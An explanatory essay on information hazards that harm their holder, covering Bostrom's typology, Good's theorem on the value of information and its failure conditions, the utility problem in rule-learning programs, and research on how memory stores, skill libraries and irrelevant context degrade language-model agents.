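# Information hazards that harm the agent who possesses the knowledge

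## When true information harms the one who holds it

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from the spread, or possible spread, of true information, and sorts such risks into more than thirty kinds. His definition excludes harm from false information, as when a patient takes a dangerous drug after reading that it is safe. Harm from true information is more surprising, because people usually gather information to make better choices.

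Discussion of information hazards mostly concerns harm to other people. Knowing the DNA sequence of the smallpox virus, for example, need not harm the person who knows it, but a weapon built from it could harm many others. Other information harms only the person who learns it, as when a reader halfway through a novel overhears the ending and loses the suspense. *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, an online essay, uses both examples and offers a rough test for the second kind, which is that the person would rather not hear the information and would say "Don't tell me that".

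A self-directed information hazard is a risk that a piece of information will harm its holder, meaning the person, organisation or AI system that possesses it. The same information can also endanger others. A courier who memorises a battle plan can endanger an army by talking, and the enemy has a reason to capture the courier to get the plan.

Writers have not settled on a name for information hazards that harm the knower. The research group Convergence Analysis suggested "knowledge hazards" or "direct information hazards". Georgia Ray (2020), in *A point of clarification on infohazard terminology*, proposed "cognitohazard". The essay with the "Don't tell me that" test proposes keeping the short form "infohazard" for harm to the knower and finding another word for everything else. The lack of an agreed term causes some confusion because many readers assume a different sense of "infohazard"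 from the one the writer intended.

### The self-directed entries in Bostrom's typology

Nine of Bostrom's entries describe, or can describe, harm to the holder.

- *Commitment hazard*: learning something weakens one's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. Blackmail cannot work on a target who has not heard the threat.
- *Knowing-too-much hazard*: possessing information makes the holder a target or an object of dislike, as when schoolmates bully a child who seems too learned.
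- *Distraction and temptation hazards*: information draws the holder's attention away from where the holder wants it, or makes a temptation harder to resist. Bostrom's examples are an advertising jingle that loops in the mind and a recovering alcoholic who reads a vivid account of a fine wine.
- *Biasing hazard*: information sets off or strengthens a bias and so leads the holder further from the truth. In one experiment, people who had just seen a wheel of fortune stop at a high number gave higher estimates of how many countries Africa has.
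- *De-biasing hazard*: information removes a bias that was doing some good. An accurate view of the odds might put off an entrepreneur whose venture would have benefited everyone.
- *Information-burying hazard*: irrelevant information makes relevant information harder to find, which raises the cost of searching for any agent with limited computing resources.
- *Neuropsychological hazard*: information has bad effects because of the particular way brains are built, effects that a more idealised mind would escape. Bostrom mentions photosensitive epilepsy, in which flickering light can trigger a seizure.
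- *Psychological reaction hazard*: information causes sadness, disappointment or some other unwelcome state of mind. Bad news and spoilers belong here.
- *Belief-constituted value hazard*: part of a person's well-being consists in what that person believes or attends to, so that information damages it directly, whether or not it causes distress. Someone who values innocence for its own sake can lose it by learning a fact.

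These entries overlap, and some conflict. The same accurate feedback on one's abilities might count as a biasing hazard for one person and a de-biasing hazard for another. Bostrom does not estimate how common or serious each hazard is. The typology supplies names and examples, but the evidence for each mechanism has to come from elsewhere.

Bostrom's "attention hazard" concerns an adversary's attention, though the term can be misread as referring to the holder's. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and public discussion of the most potent ones shortens the search, even when every fact discussed was already available. Applying the term to a holder who attends to the wrong thing extends Bostrom's meaning. His entries on distraction and information-burying fit that case as written.

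### Good's theorem

A result in decision theory seems to rule out such harm. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that an ideal decision-maker never expects to do worse by taking free information before choosing. Brian Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* reports that Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. Janina Hosiasson came close to it in a 1931 paper, which later writers neglected, according to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024).

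An agent must choose one of several acts without knowing which state the world is in. The agent assigns a probability to each state, and each act has a utility in each state (a number for how much the agent values the outcome). The expected utility of an act f, written EU(f), is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by the states' probabilities. An ideal agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

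Before picking, the agent can learn the answer to some question. The possible answers exclude one another and between them cover every possibility. On learning an answer E, the agent updates by conditionalization, which means adopting the probabilities it previously assigned on condition of E. It then picks the act with the highest expected utility given E, written EU(f | E). Good's theorem is the inequality

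Σ p(E) · max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f)

where the sum runs over the possible answers, p(E) is the probability of getting answer E, and "max" picks out the best act on the menu. The left side is the value, judged beforehand, of learning first and then choosing. The right side is the value of choosing now. The two are equal only if a single act is best whichever answer arrives, in which case the question had no bearing on the choice.

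The proof compares the informed choice with f\*, the act that looks best now. The current expected utility of f\* is the average of its expected utilities under the various answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. An agent who has learned E can still choose f\*, and will switch only to an act that looks better given E. So the informed choice does at least as well as f\* under every answer, and therefore on average.

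In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare choosing after learning which answer to a question is true to setting taxes state by state. Suppose a government wants to maximise total income but must apply one tax regime to the whole United States. If it could instead give each state the regime that is best for that state, the total could not fall, because every state would do at least as well as under the national regime. The states correspond to the possible answers.

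In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Sven Neth describes a bettor who thinks two horses, A and B, are equally likely to win tomorrow's race. A bet on either horse wins $1 if that horse comes first and loses $2 if it does not. The expected value of a bet is ½ × $1 − ½ × $2 = −$0.50, so the bettor stays out, which pays nothing.

Now suppose the bettor hears an accurate weather forecast, with rain and sunshine equally likely. Horse A has a ¾ chance of winning in rain, and horse B has a ¾ chance in sunshine. A bet on A when the forecast is rain has an expected payoff of ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 2 = 0.25, and so does a bet on B when it is sunshine. The forecast therefore raises the bettor's expected payoff from 0 to 0.25. A bet on these terms is worth making only if the horse's chance of winning exceeds two thirds, so a weaker forecast that gave one horse a 60 per cent chance would not have led the bettor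 to bet, and the expected payoff would have stayed at 0.

The informed bettor still loses $2 in one race out of four, and would have done better in that race without the information. Good's theorem allows for this. Neth distinguishes bad luck with information, which can happen to anyone, from being foreseeably worse off for having it, which the theorem rules out. Bostrom's definition covers both because it requires only a risk of harm, so the weather forecast counts as an information hazard. The harder and more useful question is when a holder should expect, before learning anything, to do worse by learning. By Good's theorem, that can happen only when one of the proof's premises fails.

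### Where the premises fail

First, the information has to be free. Ahmed and Salow count money, time and lost opportunities as costs, and Neth adds the effort of processing and storing what one learns. Nobody should read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner, or deliberate at a red light before braking. Such costs account for much of Bostrom's list. A pile of irrelevant documents, for example, does harm because somebody has to search through it.

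The proof also assumes that the agent is certain it will update correctly and then act on the result. Skyrms illustrates the point with a prisoner who firmly believes that his captor is about to put a worm into his brain that will make him conclude the opposite of whatever he observes. He has every reason to refuse an experiment, even a free one. Ordinary biases are a milder form of the same problem, and Neth argues that even an ideal maximiser of expected utility may rightly refuse free information that it merely suspects it will misjudge. Because the proof concerns the agent's confidence in its own updating, someone who is wrongly certain of their good judgement will accept the information expecting to gain, but will end up worse off.

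The proof also assumes that preferences stay fixed, since it uses one utility scale before and after learning. Neth sets aside experiences that change what a person wants. Suppose a recovering alcoholic wants at noon to stay sober, but knows that reading an enticing description will change what they want by evening. They then have a reason at noon not to read it, even though reading it does no harm by the standard of their evening preferences.

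Another condition is independence, which requires that neither the act nor the learning change the facts on which the payoffs depend. Skyrms gives an example from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Asked at the crucial moment whether he is sure it is dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. His test used up the match. Learning can also change the facts through other people, who treat a person differently according to what they think that person knows. This is how information can hurt a player in a game against others.

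Learning a fact can harm someone even when the fact is irrelevant to their decision. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a choice between a black box and a white box, where the chooser may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already guessed whether the chooser will look. If the predictor guessed that the chooser would look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white. Otherwise, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black. Suppose the chooser thinks the two guesses equally likely and reasons that nothing done now can change what is in the boxes. If the chooser doesn't look, the best choice is the white box, worth $1 on average. Whatever the weather, a chooser who looks will conclude that the predictor expected this and take the black box, which, judged beforehand, is worth only 50 cents on average.

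Finally, the proof treats beliefs as valuable only as guides to action. Schwarz gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The reader prefers the novel for its suspense, but a plot summary would spoil it and make the biography the better option. The theorem does not apply to this reader, because the proof assumes that learning changes neither the available acts nor their payoffs. This is so even if reading the novel with the villain unknown and reading it with the villain known are counted as different acts, which seems fair, because the summary then removes one of the options.

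The table matches each premise with the hazards that appear when it fails.

| Premise | How it fails | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information costs nothing to obtain, store or process | Reading and searching use up time and attention | Distraction; information-burying |
| The agent is certain of updating correctly | The agent gives a fact too much or too little weight | Biasing; neuropsychological |
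| Preferences are stable over time | A later self wants something else | Temptation; commitment to one's own plans |
| Acts and learning leave the relevant facts alone | Others react to what the agent knows | Commitment towards others; knowing-too-much |
| Beliefs have no value in themselves | The agent cares about what it believes, or suffers from it | Psychological reaction; belief-constituted value |

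De-biasing hazard belongs in more than one row. Bostrom suggests that people who overrate themselves may be happier, which gives the belief a value of its own. He also suggests that their confidence may win them allies and promotions, a benefit that depends on how others react.

Ahmed and Salow identify two further premises that have no counterpart in Bostrom's list. One is that observation is exact, and they give an example in which it is not. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59, and a glance locates the hand only to within one position on either side. A bettor can buy a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the position is odd, or a ticket at the same price that pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, the bettor would lose 10 cents on average with either ticket, so buys neither. Suppose the hand is at 53. A glance leaves 52, 53 and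 54 open. Two of those are even, so the "even" ticket seems to have a two-thirds chance of winning, and the bettor buys it and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so the bettor can work out in advance that looking means losing 60 cents.

One objection is that a bettor who knows the set-up could work out where the hand is, because 52, 53 and 54 remain open only when it is at 53. Ahmed and Salow reply that the bettor cannot tell exactly which three positions remain open after the glance, since that would take sharper eyesight than the example allows. Philosophers disagree about whether perception ever works like this. If it does, Good's proof does not apply, because it requires possible results that exclude one another, and the possible results of the glance overlap.

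The other premise is that the agent cares only about expected utility. Some people also dislike variability for its own sake, and some decision theorists think this is reasonable. In the tax analogy, such people are like a government that cares about equality between states as well as total income. Choosing the best regime for each state separately could leave the country more unequal than a single national regime would. Similarly, making the best choice under each possible answer could create an overall gamble that such a person would rather avoid.

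These cases violate different premises of the theorem, and telling the premises apart shows which remedy suits each hazard. An agent who is short of time needs a filter for irrelevant material, while a target of blackmail needs a way to stay out of the blackmailer's reach. The philosopher Wheeler describes a piece of Bayesian lore that defends the theorem by holding that the supposed exceptions always involve a hidden cost of learning, which makes them ordinary trade-offs. Blackmail can be described this way, with the ransom as a cost of having read the letter, but the description hides the differences between the remedies.

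Neth notes another limit of the theorem, which Good himself found in 1974. The argument does not extend to deciding whether *someone else* should learn more before making a choice. The other person may start from different probabilities, and may respond to the same fact with a choice that looks bad from outside. Good's theorem therefore does not show that a parent or an employer who withholds a fact is making a mistake, though they may be.

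### What counts as harm to an AI system

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It answers questions and writes documents by making such predictions repeatedly. Both the information that training has left in its internal settings and the text it is given at the time can affect its answers. An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal. Today it is usually a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a means of running code, and it reads the result of each step before taking the next. In doing so, it takes in much material that nobody selected for it.

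Bostrom's typology has a separate category, "information system hazard", for non-human information systems whose behaviour is made worse by their inputs. The examples are mostly computer viruses, network attacks and malfunctions. An AI agent is an information system, but it also reads evidence and chooses among acts, so we can check whether each premise of Good's theorem holds for it. Neth argues against being certain about one's own updating, and adds in a footnote that AI agents could malfunction too, as plausibly could any agent with a physical form.

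For an AI system, "harm" here means doing worse at its goals or tasks. Suppose an agent must buy a used car as cheaply as possible. If reading the client's maximum price leads it to settle for a higher price than it otherwise would have, the information has harmed it. An agent can be harmed in this sense without feeling anything or having interests of its own. Researchers can measure the harm by giving an agent the same task with and without the information and comparing the results. Harm to the agent is distinct from harm to others, since an agent that buys the car at a good price and then publishes the client's bank details has harmed the client but succeeded at its task.

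The last row of the table needs more care under this definition. Bad news can leave a person worse off even if it doesn't change what they do, but an AI system counts as worse off only if the news affects its work.

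## When a larger store of knowledge slows a reasoner down

Real reasoners need time and effort to store and search knowledge, so irrelevant information can make relevant information harder to find. Bostrom calls this the information-burying hazard and notes that lawyers sometimes exploit it. A defence team that has to hand over incriminating documents may bury them in so much archive material that the prosecution cannot find them in time for the trial.

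A reasoner can also slow itself down by learning. Bostrom adds in a footnote that excess knowledge may lead to worse solutions as well as longer searches, and cites experiments on an AI program. In *The Role of Forgetting in Learning*, Markovitch and Scott (1988) had the program learn to find its way through state spaces, networks of situations joined by possible moves, like the positions of a sliding puzzle. Most of what it learned had negative value, even though it was correct and came from solving similar problems.

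### The utility problem

Several learning programs of the 1980s had this problem. One was PRODIGY, which solved problems by trying a move, looking at where it led, and backing up if it led nowhere. From its successes and failures it wrote "control rules", such as a rule to avoid a certain move in a certain kind of situation. A good control rule saves the program a lot of searching, but the program has to check at every step which rules apply, and this takes time even when none do. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) concluded in *Acquiring effective search control rules* that the time a rule saves over all its uses must exceed the total time spent testing whether it applies. Otherwise, learning the rule slows the program down, which researchers named the utility problem.

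Markovitch and Scott (1993), in *Information Filtering*, give the measure that PRODIGY used:

utility = (average time saved × probability of application) − average matching cost

Suppose a program checks at every step whether a rule applies. Each check takes 1 millisecond, and the rule applies at one step in a hundred, saving 50 milliseconds when it does. Its utility is 50 × 0.01 − 1 = −0.5 milliseconds per step, so the program would finish sooner without the rule, even though the rule is true and helps every time it applies. On a different set of problems, where the rule applied at one step in 25, its utility would be +1 millisecond per step. Whether the rule slows the program therefore depends on the problems as well as the rule.

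PRODIGY derived its control rules from knowledge it already had about the problem and its own workings. Such rules would neither help nor hurt an ideal reasoner, which sees every consequence of its knowledge at once. They can help or hurt a real program because reasoning takes time.

Checking one rule takes a program little time, but checking many can take more time than the rules save. Francis and Ram (1994), in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, call this "swamping" and work out when it sets in. Suppose a problem needs 1,000 steps of blind search but only 10 steps with perfect guidance, and each step takes one unit of time before any rule checking. Rules can then save at most 990 units, however many there are, while the time spent checking them grows with their number. If each check takes 0.01 units, a library of K rules adds 0.01K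 units to each of the 10 steps, or 0.1K in all. With more than 9,900 rules, the program is slower than one that has learned nothing.

A larger store slows a program more when the program searches it more often. Francis and Ram compare rule learners, which search their store at every step of a problem, with case-based reasoners, which search once per problem for a similar past problem and adapt its solution. With the same numbers, a case-based reasoner would not reach the break-even point until it had 99,000 stored cases.

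### Forgetting as a remedy

PRODIGY dealt with this by monitoring each new rule in use and discarding it if it took more time than it saved. Zito-Wolf (1991) reports in *Book Review*, a review of Minton's book on the system, that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20 per cent of the rules it generated. With those, it solved problems two to three times as fast as before, nearly matching its performance with hand-written rules. The tests covered stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. Minton's comparisons showed that discarding bad rules and rewriting good ones to make them faster to check were both critical to the speed-up.

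Markovitch and Scott's 1988 program, FUNES, stored "macros", sequences of moves that it could reuse as a single move. Deleting macros according to how often the program used them and how much search they saved made it much more efficient. Strangely, deleting macros at random improved it just as much. FUNES had learned many routes between the same points, so whichever macros it lost, another route remained, and it had fewer options to consider at each step.

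This exposes a weakness in Minton's measure, which scores each rule separately. The value of a macro depends on which others the program has, so two macros that lead to the same place may both look useful when only one is needed. Finding the best collection would mean testing every subset, and even 30 macros have more than a billion subsets, so practical systems have to use estimates. Random deletion worked for FUNES because its store was full of near-duplicates, so the result doesn't justify deleting at random from a store that has few.

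Withholding knowledge at the right moment can work better than deleting it. Another of Markovitch and Scott's programs, LASSY, stored lemmas, or statements it had already proved, to avoid proving them again. The lemmas were correct, but they could make the search for a proof grow exponentially, because the program had more routes to try before it failed on a goal that could not be proved. A filter solved this by keeping the lemmas but blocking their use on goals that were likely to fail.

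Markovitch and Scott knew of no harmful knowledge that was correct, significantly relevant and not redundant. This limits the hazard, at least for programs like theirs, which worked alone and had no opponents.

### Memories and skills in language-model agents

Agents built on language models also accumulate knowledge, mostly as text kept outside the model. An agent may save records of past tasks, or a library of "skills", which are written instructions for particular kinds of work. For each new task, the agent or a separate search program selects the items that seem relevant. A large store makes this selection harder, which is a separate problem from how irrelevant text affects the model once it has been selected. A bad selection often leads to a wrong answer as well as lost time.

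Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, gave three agents long series of tasks and varied what they remembered. One agent wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, another planned the path of a car, and the third identified attacks on a network of devices. For each task, the agent looked up one to four similar past tasks to use as examples. The table shows each agent's percentage score, with the final number of stored records in brackets.

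| What the agent kept | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting examples only | 16.9 (100) | 40.5 (180) | 60.3 (100) |
| Everything | 13.0 (2,411) | 32.5 (2,125) | 60.0 (1,300) |
| Results that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |
| The same, minus records that proved poor guides | 42.7 (784) | 51.8 (846) | 67.7 (755) |
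| The same, minus rarely used records as well | 42.9 (248) | 49.8 (323) | 63.5 (82) |

Two of the agents did clearly worse when they kept everything than when they kept only their starting examples, and the third did about equally well. Most of the damage came from the agents' own errors. An agent would look up a past mistake, copy it, and store the copy as another example. The size of the store was not the main cause, because the stores of checked results also grew to around a thousand records and produced much better scores. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so harm from stored errors is mostly a different problem from the one Markovitch and Scott studied.

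The fourth row of the table is closer to theirs. Some records that had passed the check resembled later tasks but were poor guides to them, and deleting these after repeated bad results improved all three agents. Many records were also redundant, since deleting only the rarely used ones cut the health agent's checked store from 1,012 to 302 without lowering its score.

Deletion can also do harm when the evaluator is unreliable. In another version of the experiment, a language model without access to the known answers decided which results were good enough to keep. When its verdicts were also used to delete examples based on their past results, the network agent's score fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent. Xiong and colleagues attribute such losses to the evaluator's mistakes, which sometimes led to helpful examples being removed.

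Studies of skill libraries come closer to isolating the effect of size. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could pick the right skill from libraries of 5 to 200. Accuracy stayed high until the library reached a critical size, then dropped sharply. The drop depended heavily on how easily the models could confuse one skill with another, so 200 clearly distinct skills would presumably cause less trouble than 200 near-synonyms.

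*Skill-Use* (2026) reports a different pattern. It placed one useful skill in a library with 0, 9, 19 or 29 others drawn at random. Performance dropped by the time the library held ten skills, especially for weaker models, and adding more made little further difference. In most of the failures with larger libraries, the agent used no skill at all. A difference in the tasks may help explain the two results, since Li's agents had to choose among skills, whereas the *Skill-Use* agents first had to notice that any skill was relevant. Both GPT-4o models are also far behind the best systems of late 2026, which may cope with larger libraries.

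### How far better indexing helps

One reply is that a large store of knowledge does no harm if it is well indexed. Minton's formula makes this plausible. If a better index cut the time needed to check the rule in the earlier example from 1 millisecond to 0.2, the rule's utility would rise from −0.5 to +0.3 milliseconds per step, and there would be no reason to delete it.

Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, objected that forgetting prevents a slowdown only by keeping the store small, while AI would eventually need vast amounts of knowledge. He ran experiments on seven programs, each of which learned at least 100,000 rules. The standard matching method of the time spent much of its time needlessly on rules that could not yet apply because one of their conditions had no match. Doorenbos's method disconnects the relevant part of such a rule until the missing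 match appears.

With the standard method, all seven programs took longer to solve the test problems after learning, and five took more than ten times as long. With the new method, four of them became faster after learning. One program's time had risen from 1,256 to 13,278 seconds with the standard method, but fell from 959 to 624 with the new one. The other three programs still slowed down, one of them to almost a fifth of its original speed. These three had learned their rules to classify things more accurately, not to save time, so some slowdown was acceptable.

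No known method guarantees fast matching for every large set of rules. Doorenbos conjectured that none exists, even for simple rules that only test whether certain symbols are present, unless one knows in advance what the rules will be like. The conjecture concerns the worst case, which may be rare in practice. The new method performed very well on six of the seven programs, although nobody had designed the programs with large rule sets in mind.

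Indexing also limits how much text language-model agents process. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) measured this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. When the library grew from 500 to 2,000 skills, an agent that loaded every skill increased its average use from 1.93 million tokens to 5.84 million. An agent that retrieved skills by similarity to the task stayed between 1.10 and 1.24 million.

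The effect on the quality of the work is less reliable. In one set of tests with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, similarity search scored 19.3 per cent and loading everything scored 25.0 per cent, though similarity search scored higher on a second set. According to *SkillDAG* (2026), similarity search probably falls short because it can miss a skill the task depends on and add others that are redundant or get in the way. For instance, a request for a chart may not resemble the data-cleaning skill it depends on. *Graph-of-Skills* proposed an index that also records which skills depend on which, and this raised the score on the first set to 31.0 per cent.

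Better organisation seems to delay the decline more often than it prevents it. *SkillAlign* (2026) compared full skill texts with compressed descriptions on simulated household tasks. At 1,000 skills, the agent scored 47.9 with the full texts and 72.1 with the compressed ones, but performance dropped again at 2,000. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, finds the same tendency for hierarchies, graphs and more careful ranking of search results, but cautions that researchers have not yet compared these methods in the same set-up.

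*SkillOps* (2026) compares two search methods on libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills. As the library grew, success fell from 42.7 to 35.9 per cent with a hybrid search method but rose from 42.7 to 49.0 per cent with a graph-based index. The larger libraries also contained a higher proportion of degraded skills, so size alone may not explain the fall, though the graph-based index improved on the same libraries.

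## Distraction by irrelevant text in language models

Whatever an agent retrieves from a store goes into the language model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. Text that is irrelevant to the task, known as a distractor, can still affect the model's answer. Reading a distractor would not make an ideal reasoner perform worse, but it often does this to language models, even on problems they can solve without it.

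### From one irrelevant sentence to many

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added single sentences to school maths problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the task is to find Jessica's current age, which is 24. The altered version adds that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. This sentence names people from the original problem and includes a number that looks useful, but it doesn't affect the answer.

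The experiment used 100 problems that at least one of the tested prompting methods could solve. OpenAI's Codex model, working step by step, solved 95 per cent of the original problems but only 72.4 per cent of a sample of 4,000 versions with irrelevant text added. It solved every version of only 6 of the 100 problems. Its accuracy was 63.1 per cent with added sentences on the topic of the problem and 80.7 per cent with sentences about something else.

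Codex is now a very old model, and each problem had only one distractor. Yang, Huang and colleagues varied the number of distractors in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025). They generated maths problems from diagrams showing which quantities depend on which. For example, a campus has three supermarkets of a certain kind, and a science park has one more than the campus. Only the chain of quantities leading to the answer matters, so the researchers could add other quantities to the diagram as distractors without changing the solution.

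All six models tested got worse as the number of distractors rose from 1 to 15. On five-step problems, the share of solutions with every step correct fell from 43 to 19 per cent for Grok-3-Beta and from 26 to 2 per cent for GPT-4.1. The decline was less steep on shorter problems. This measure is strict because one wrong step fails the whole solution. The accuracy of the models' final answers fell less.

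The harm distractors do depends on more than their number, since some models can cope with far more of them on other tasks. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave open-weight models a four-step deduction surrounded by irrelevant rules. Most were stable with 32 rules, and several, including Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b, still solved every problem with 128. Three of the smaller models fell to 80 per cent accuracy with 128, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had already fallen to 65 per cent with 64.

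### Competing text does more harm than extra text

A distractor seems to do the most harm when a model could mistake it for part of the answer. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) tested this in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* with CogLoadBench, a benchmark that keeps a problem fixed and changes only how the prompt presents it. They ran it on five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

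Moderate numbers of extra maths problems only slightly lowered the models' accuracy on a target maths problem, while extra analogy puzzles lowered accuracy on a target analogy more. In these puzzles the model must infer a hidden rule from examples, and each extra puzzle adds examples of a different rule. Making the distractors more similar to the target also lowered accuracy on maths and analogies. It did not lower accuracy on chains of facts about named things, where the names in the question identify which chain to follow.

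Some of the largest losses came from reordering the prompt without adding text. When the researchers shuffled the statements of the target problem among those of the distractors, accuracy on maths fell from 89.5 to 55.1 per cent. Prompt length therefore cannot fully explain the losses. A model also has to work out which statements belong together, and irrelevant statements in between make that harder.

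Gupta and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two larger Qwen3 models on real documents. The models had to find clauses in legal contracts or answer questions about scientific papers. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct ones. The average score fell by 26.9 points to 47.5 as the number of contract excerpts rose from 1 to 50, and by 22 points to 23.7 as the number of scientific papers rose from 1 to 7.

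The added documents in these tests were random, so extra text alone did considerable harm. The models may still have confused them with the right document, because most contracts contain the same few kinds of clauses.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of unrelated text and irrelevant text that resembles the question. They gave seven models questions from eleven existing tests of reasoning, answering questions about documents, social bias and tool use. They presented each question alone, with a random document, with a random past conversation, or with a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

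Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 on the questions alone, 70.8 with a random document added, 62.5 with a random conversation and 48.0 with a look-alike passage. The drop varied greatly between tests. Look-alike passages lowered its score from 87.3 to 37.4 on questions that required combining facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition maths.

The average scores of the seven models fell by between 7.6 and 80.6 per cent. The largest drop is partly due to Lee and colleagues' use of a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. That model scored only 0.8 on one of the tool tests. With an ordinary average of the same eleven scores, its drop would be about 45 per cent.

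Lee and colleagues also argue that random text can weaken a model's safety training. They cite a fall in Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the social-bias test from 94.0 to 60.5, but that fall came with the look-alike passages. With random documents the score was 90.0, which is much weaker evidence for the claim. The look-alike passages are also a less clear case of an information hazard, because a language model made them up for the purpose and they need not be true.

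Similar names alone may not distract a strong model. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models performed well despite distractors about fictional characters whose names resembled the correct character's. The result is tentative because about a third of the requests to Claude Sonnet 4 failed, possibly including the hardest.

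### Shorter reasoning

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, which lets them check and correct their work. Irrelevant text can make them stop reasoning sooner. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five such models 400 olympiad-level maths problems, with and without a long stretch of text from Shakespeare's plays before each problem.

| Model | Correct without Shakespeare (%) | Correct with it (%) | Tokens of reasoning without it | Tokens of reasoning with it |
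| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

The models did not seem confused about the task. In the reasoning that the researchers read, from Qwen3-32B on easier problems, the model mentioned the plays briefly or not at all. It reached a first candidate answer only about 12 per cent sooner than without the plays, but the reasoning after that point, where a model usually checks its work, was 36 per cent shorter.

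Irrelevant text in the prompt made the model less likely to carry on checking its reasoning, even when the earlier steps were the same. The researchers took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens, and let the model write them again. With no irrelevant text in the prompt, the model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21 per cent of the time. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare before the same reasoning, it did so 46 per cent of the time, and it wrote words like "wait" and "alternatively" less often. The shorter reasoning therefore can't be explained only by earlier steps having gone better and needing less checking.

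This does not always lead to worse answers. The largest reduction in the study, 74 per cent, was for Gemini 3 Flash on science questions that followed an unrelated exchange. Its accuracy fell only from 89.6 to 88.7 per cent, so much of the checking had probably been unnecessary. In a separate test on two models, the losses were mostly on medium and hard problems.

Distracting text can also lengthen a model's reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that as distractors became more similar to the question, models wrote more reasoning and answered less accurately. They suggest that a model uses the extra tokens to examine whether the distractor matters. Reasoning length is therefore a poor sign of whether a model has been distracted.

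### Stable averages that hide changed answers

Irrelevant text can change many of a model's individual answers without changing its average score. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and irrelevant text makes it fail five it used to get right and solve five it used to fail, it still scores 80.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found this pattern in eight models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They placed 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four standard tests. Each model answered each question 20 times with such text and 20 times without, and the researchers estimated how much of the difference was due to chance. Average accuracy on any test changed by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4.

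Irrelevant text lowered GPT-5.4's average score on one broad test of academic knowledge by 2.1 points, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by 26.2 points. The same text made some other questions easier. GPT-5.5 was steadier, losing 10 points on its worst-affected tenth. On a graduate-level science test, Mistral-Large-3 lost 53.2 points on its worst-affected tenth. Random web pages also made answers unstable, so the effect does not depend on the text being meaningless.

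By the standard of Good's theorem, much of this is bad luck. Over many equally important questions, a user should expect to lose little by leaving the irrelevant text in. But when the stakes differ, gaining a correct answer to a trivial question does not make up for an error that leads an agent to delete the wrong file. No one can tell from the questions alone which answers will change, because the affected questions were almost entirely different from one model to the next.

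In most of these tests, the models answered with little or no written reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.4 reason briefly, the instability fell sharply, but some questions were still badly affected, and more reasoning did not reliably help. This partly explains why an extra sentence that misled Codex may have little effect on a recent model with time to check its work. The shortened reasoning in Rodionov and colleagues' experiment is therefore more worrying, because irrelevant text can reduce the checking that would otherwise protect the model from it.

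### Agents and more recent models

Irrelevant text can do more harm when a model works as an agent and uses tools. Lee and colleagues gave reasoning models tools such as a search function and a calculator. The tools improved results when the input was clean, but when it contained any of the three kinds of distractor, the models did worse with the tools than without them. The researchers attribute this to models relying too heavily on what the tools return. A mistaken idea from a distractor can also prompt another search, which brings in more irrelevant text.

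In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models as agents on tasks they had altered by removing information, adding irrelevant information or introducing errors. Every model did worse after these changes, both on professional tasks in banking, consulting and law and on tasks that involved operating software applications. On the professional tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol's score fell from 85.5 to 80.6 and Claude Opus 5's from 81.0 to 68.2. On the software tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol's score fell from 34.0 to 29.7 and Claude Opus 5's from 32.0 to 28.3.

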